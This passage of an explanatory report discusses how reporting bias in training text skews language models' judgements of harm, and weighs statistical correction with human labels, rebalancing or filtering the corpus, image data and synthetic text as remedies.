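Subgroup averages can also stay wrong after the correction. Suppose half the reports describe vivid accidents, which the model rates 7 on average, and half describe slow pollution, which it rates 5. People rate both 5. The model's average error is one point, so subtracting one point gives the correct overall mean of 5. But subtracting one point from each group gives 6 for accidents and 4 for pollution, which leaves the two-point gap between them unchanged. To compare the groups, researchers need enough human labels in each to estimate a separate correction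 for it.

The sample must also be random. If people label only the reports that the model rates as serious, the second term measures the model's error on those reports and may be wrong for the rest. Any stigma or other skew in the human ratings also carries over into the result.

### Rebalancing the training text

The remaining option is to change the training data. A developer could delete some of the text about over-reported hazards or give more weight to text about neglected ones.

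A developer who used deletion alone to make news coverage proportional to deaths would have to delete nearly all the articles on some causes. Based on Our World in Data's figures for news coverage, a developer who kept every article on heart disease and cancer could keep about one in 340 on homicide and one in 144,000 on terrorism. The model would then learn almost nothing about terrorism, including how rarely it kills. Repeating the articles on heart disease instead would avoid this but add no new facts.

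Deleting every page that mentions murder could also remove the mortality statistics that may let a model correct for the skew from crime stories. A filter that excludes particular sites misses copies on other sites, such as republished Chinese state media.

Filtering training data cannot add what people leave out of their writing. Paik and colleagues found that in Google Books, objects with one typical colour appear with a colour word in 5.6% of mentions, compared with 20.3% for objects that can be any colour. They argue that this reporting bias is innate to human communication, and that modern models need too much text for it to be feasible to eliminate the bias from all training data.

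Choosing a more sober source may not help either. For objects with one typical colour, colour counts from Wikipedia had an average rank correlation of 0.27 with people's ratings, compared with 0.42 for counts from books. This may be partly because Wikipedia is much smaller, so many of its counts rest on few examples.

Other kinds of data can supply some of what is missing. Paik and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images with captions. They used people's colour ratings of up to 311 objects to train a small program to predict colours from each model's internal representations, then tested it on objects it had not seen. The average correlation with people's ratings was 0.64 for CLIP and about 0.55 for the best text-only model. Images therefore helped only partly, and these models are now old.

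Pictures are less likely to help with judgements of harm, because many harms are invisible. The image models in *EMBGuard* named fire too often and missed contamination. A developer could instead write the missing text, for example by turning mortality tables into ordinary sentences about common illnesses. This would add facts about frequency, but someone would still have to decide how much text to write about each hazard.

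The evidence that changing a corpus changes judgements of harm is indirect. Feng and colleagues gave small models extra pretraining on partisan news, which changed which groups the models were best at detecting abuse against. Allaham and Diakopoulos fine-tuned models on news, which changed the kinds of harm the models listed. Both experiments added selected text late in training, when it tends to have the most influence. Neither tested whether rebalancing a skewed corpus changes estimates of deaths or severity, so how much rebalancing would help, if at all, is unknown.
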